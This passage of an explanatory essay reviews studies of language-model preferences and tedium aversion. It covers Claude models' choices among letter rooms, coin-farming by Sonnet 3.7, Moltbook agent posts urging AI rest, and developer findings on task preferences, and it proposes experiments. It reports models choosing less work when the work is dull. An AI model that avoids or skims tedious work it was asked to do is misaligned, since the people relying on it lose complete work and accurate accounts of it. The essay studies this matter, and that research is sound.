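Models can also show their preferences by what they give up. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about. They then put each model in a simulated building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics. The other rooms had letters containing coding problems, repetitive tasks such as listing facts, or criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could move freely, and it answered every letter it opened. The table shows how many letters of each kind two of the models read in an average session.

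| Letters | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite topics | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Coding problems | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Repetitive tasks | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Criticism | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Both models read most about the topics they had said they liked. The third model, Sonnet 3.7, showed almost no preference. None of the three clearly avoided the repetitive tasks, which involved answering letters. Opus 4 read about as many of these letters as coding problems, and Sonnet 3.7 read slightly more. But answering one dull letter is a much smaller chore than converting 160 temperatures, so this doesn't contradict the later finding about tedium.

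Tagliabue and Dung then charged 20 coins to enter the favourite room, but only two to enter the room full of criticism. Opus 4 still read more letters in its favourite room than in any other. Its preference seems strong enough to pay for, though the price may not have meant much because the coins had no other use.

When the rooms gave coins instead, 20 for the critical room and two for the favourite one, both Sonnet models switched to the critical room. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, which took more than 57 visits, even though the coins were worthless.

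Opus 4 often stopped in the hallway and wrote that it needed "to pause and integrate these experiences". Sonnet 4 sometimes stopped reading and described "a curious state of completion". Both kinds of pause sound like rest, though the software may have contributed to Sonnet 4's. The software reported the number of letters only early in the session and kept only the last 100 actions in the model's context, so information about unread letters eventually disappeared from the context.

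Tagliabue and Dung also gave models a questionnaire about well-being, scored from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178, but its average rose to 204 when they told it to put its answers in a block of computer code. Sonnet 3.7 went from 210 to 253 after rating an unrelated dialogue between two people on a park bench. If changes like these can alter a model's account of how it is doing, asking it whether it feels bored is unlikely to show whether it does.

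### An AI agent recommends meditation

In February 2026 an AI agent published a post called "On Rest and Meditation for AI Agents" on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agent complained that people "don't budget for AI rest" and recommended resting through a repetitive task, reciting a Buddhist mantra 108 times in a ten-minute session every morning.

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this post and another that gives the opposite advice, urging agents to get up at three in the morning and finish a useful job while their owners slept. Dube and colleagues analysed more than 360,000 posts, so anyone looking for an AI that wants to rest, or one that wants to work all night, can find an example. They didn't measure how common either attitude was.

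Dube and colleagues inspected the software that runs most of the agents. Before an agent reads a post, the software gives it about 25,000 tokens of other material, while a typical post adds about 200. The material includes files that describe the agent's identity, with instructions such as "Have opinions" and "You're becoming someone", and a statement that it wakes up fresh in each session. The researchers argue that anxious posts about an agent's condition are predictable given text like this and what the model learned from human writing about mortality and loss.

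The exact figures come from one agent's setup, and other agents have different identity files. People may also have shaped many of the posts. Dube and colleagues cite an estimate that 54.8 percent of Moltbook's agents showed signs of human influence. The post about meditation is therefore poor evidence that the model behind it would ask for rest without such prompting.

### What developers have found

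Some developers now publish what their models prefer to do. Anthropic included a section on task preferences in its 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Task Preferences*, a set of notes on the card, the company had its models choose between pairs of tasks drawn from 3,600. All the models tended to prefer helpful, harmless and difficult tasks. Mythos Preview had the strongest preference for difficulty and was the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more independence.

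This fits the finding about tedium fairly well, since converting temperatures is easy and requires little independence. But most of the pattern also matches what Anthropic wants from its models, so it could be a direct result of training.

Anthropic also lets copies of a model talk to each other with no set topic. Earlier Claude models sometimes ended up in what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. Conversations between copies of Mythos Preview were more often about uncertainty, and 55 percent ended with the copies coherently discussing their own conversation, according to *Section 7* of the same notes. Because these tendencies changed between generations of models, neither is likely to be a general feature of intelligent machines.

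Training can also change what models report about themselves. Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if someone had trained it how to answer them. His post *Claude Opus 5*, about a later model, reports Anthropic's finding that the model's mood usually seemed close to neutral. The model also said that its own reports were unreliable 97 percent of the time. Other companies have trained their models to avoid such questions. When Tagliabue and Dung tried their questionnaire on a range of commercial models, most refused it in up to 80 to 100 percent of attempts.

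### Where the behaviour might come from

Human writing is an obvious source of these preferences. People complain about data entry far more than about inventing jokes, and a model that learned to predict their words could easily have learned to make similar choices. More capable models might imitate people better, which would explain why the tedium gap grows. Imitation explains the essays less well, because it is hard to believe that 84 percent of 400 people would write something contemplative if they could write about anything. The models may instead be imitating what people expect a thoughtful AI to write.

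Later training is another possible source. Wang and colleagues think it is unlikely to cause tedium aversion, because customers want AI to do tedious work and developers have good reason to reward it. But developers can teach a habit by accident. They might reward short answers to simple requests, for example, or punish mistakes in long lists. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are built on the same underlying model, but R1 had extra training in reasoning. In Kellogg's test, R1 regularly escaped from repetition and V3 did not.

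Some prompts also resemble a familiar story opening, in which an AI suddenly has no task and complete freedom, and the model may continue the story. This could explain much of what happened in Szeider's runs and on Moltbook. It is less convincing for the tedium experiment, where the model only had to pick one of two lists described in the prompt. That prompt contained nothing about freedom, feelings or the model's nature.

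Any of these causes could produce a stable preference, meaning one that lasts across situations and affects what the model does when something is at stake. Imitation can produce lasting traits. People pick up their accents that way, for example, and usually keep them for life. So even if someone proved that tedium aversion came from human writing, we would still need to find out how robust it was.

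### How to tell them apart

Wang and colleagues could not test models trained only on text, with no later training. Researchers could do so with an open model whose developers saved copies from every stage, such as the OLMo model used to track reasoning about shutdown. The copy trained only on text wouldn't follow instructions, but experimenters could show it a few examples of someone choosing between two lists and measure which choice it predicted next. If this copy already showed the tedium gap, the gap came from the text, but if the gap appeared only after a later stage, something in that stage caused or revealed it.

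The experimenters could then change the text. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, developed a suitable method for a different question. They trained copies of one model on different sets of invented documents about the same 1,625 situations in which people use AI. The sets differed only in those people's motives, such as helping others or exploiting them. The models then played a game in which they could send up to $10 to another player, who might send some back. When the other player had a record of ten exploitative exchanges, models trained on documents about helpful users sent $4.30 on average, while those trained on documents about exploitative users sent $0.08.

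Kumar and colleagues showed that descriptions of people can change how a model treats them. To study tedium, researchers could write two matched sets of documents about AI systems doing office work, one in which the systems get fed up with repetitive jobs and one in which they don't mind. If the tedium gap grew after training on the first set and shrank after training on the second, that would be evidence that models can learn it from what people write about AI.

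The tasks would also need better controls. Copying out a list of words is tedious, but a good model almost never gets it wrong. If models still chose a shorter list over a longer one, avoiding mistakes couldn't be the main reason.

To test whether the preference matters outside a forced choice, the researchers could give a model 160 records to check as part of an ordinary job and see whether it stops early or gets careless. A model might choose the shorter list whenever it can and still do the longer one well when someone needs it. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) also measures choice and performance separately. One experiment records which of two tasks a model picks. In another, a second model judges the quality and effort of the first model's work on each task when given it on its own.

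Finally, they could train the model to prefer the longer list for Roman numerals, then test it on temperatures and alphabetical sorting. If the gap disappeared for all three tasks, the original preference would be easy to remove. If it disappeared only for Roman numerals, developers might have to find and correct the preference one task at a time.

### What this means for a more capable system

Systems that learn from human writing may act bored even though they aren't human. Some of today's models already choose less work when the work is dull, and their developers apparently didn't plan this. Someone relying on such a model to read thousands of safety reports should check that it reads them all, whether or not it can feel boredom.

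These results also give little reason to hope that a superintelligence would tire of a pointless goal. More training could remove the habit, and companies have good reason to try because they make money from tedious work. Traits can also change a great deal within a single stage of training, as OLMo's reasoning about shutdown did. And if a system became able to direct its own training, it might treat an aversion to dull work as a fault to correct, because the aversion would interfere with nearly any goal it had.

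The tedium experiment also gave the models no reason to want more conversions, whereas the cube-maker wants the cubes. A model that chooses 80 over 160 when nothing depends on the answer is like a person who picks the shorter of two queues. To learn whether tedium could turn a system away from a long-term aim, researchers would have to make dull work necessary for something the model was already trying to achieve. The closest case so far is Sonnet 3.7, which repeatedly entered and left the same room to accumulate useless coins and was still doing it when the session ended.
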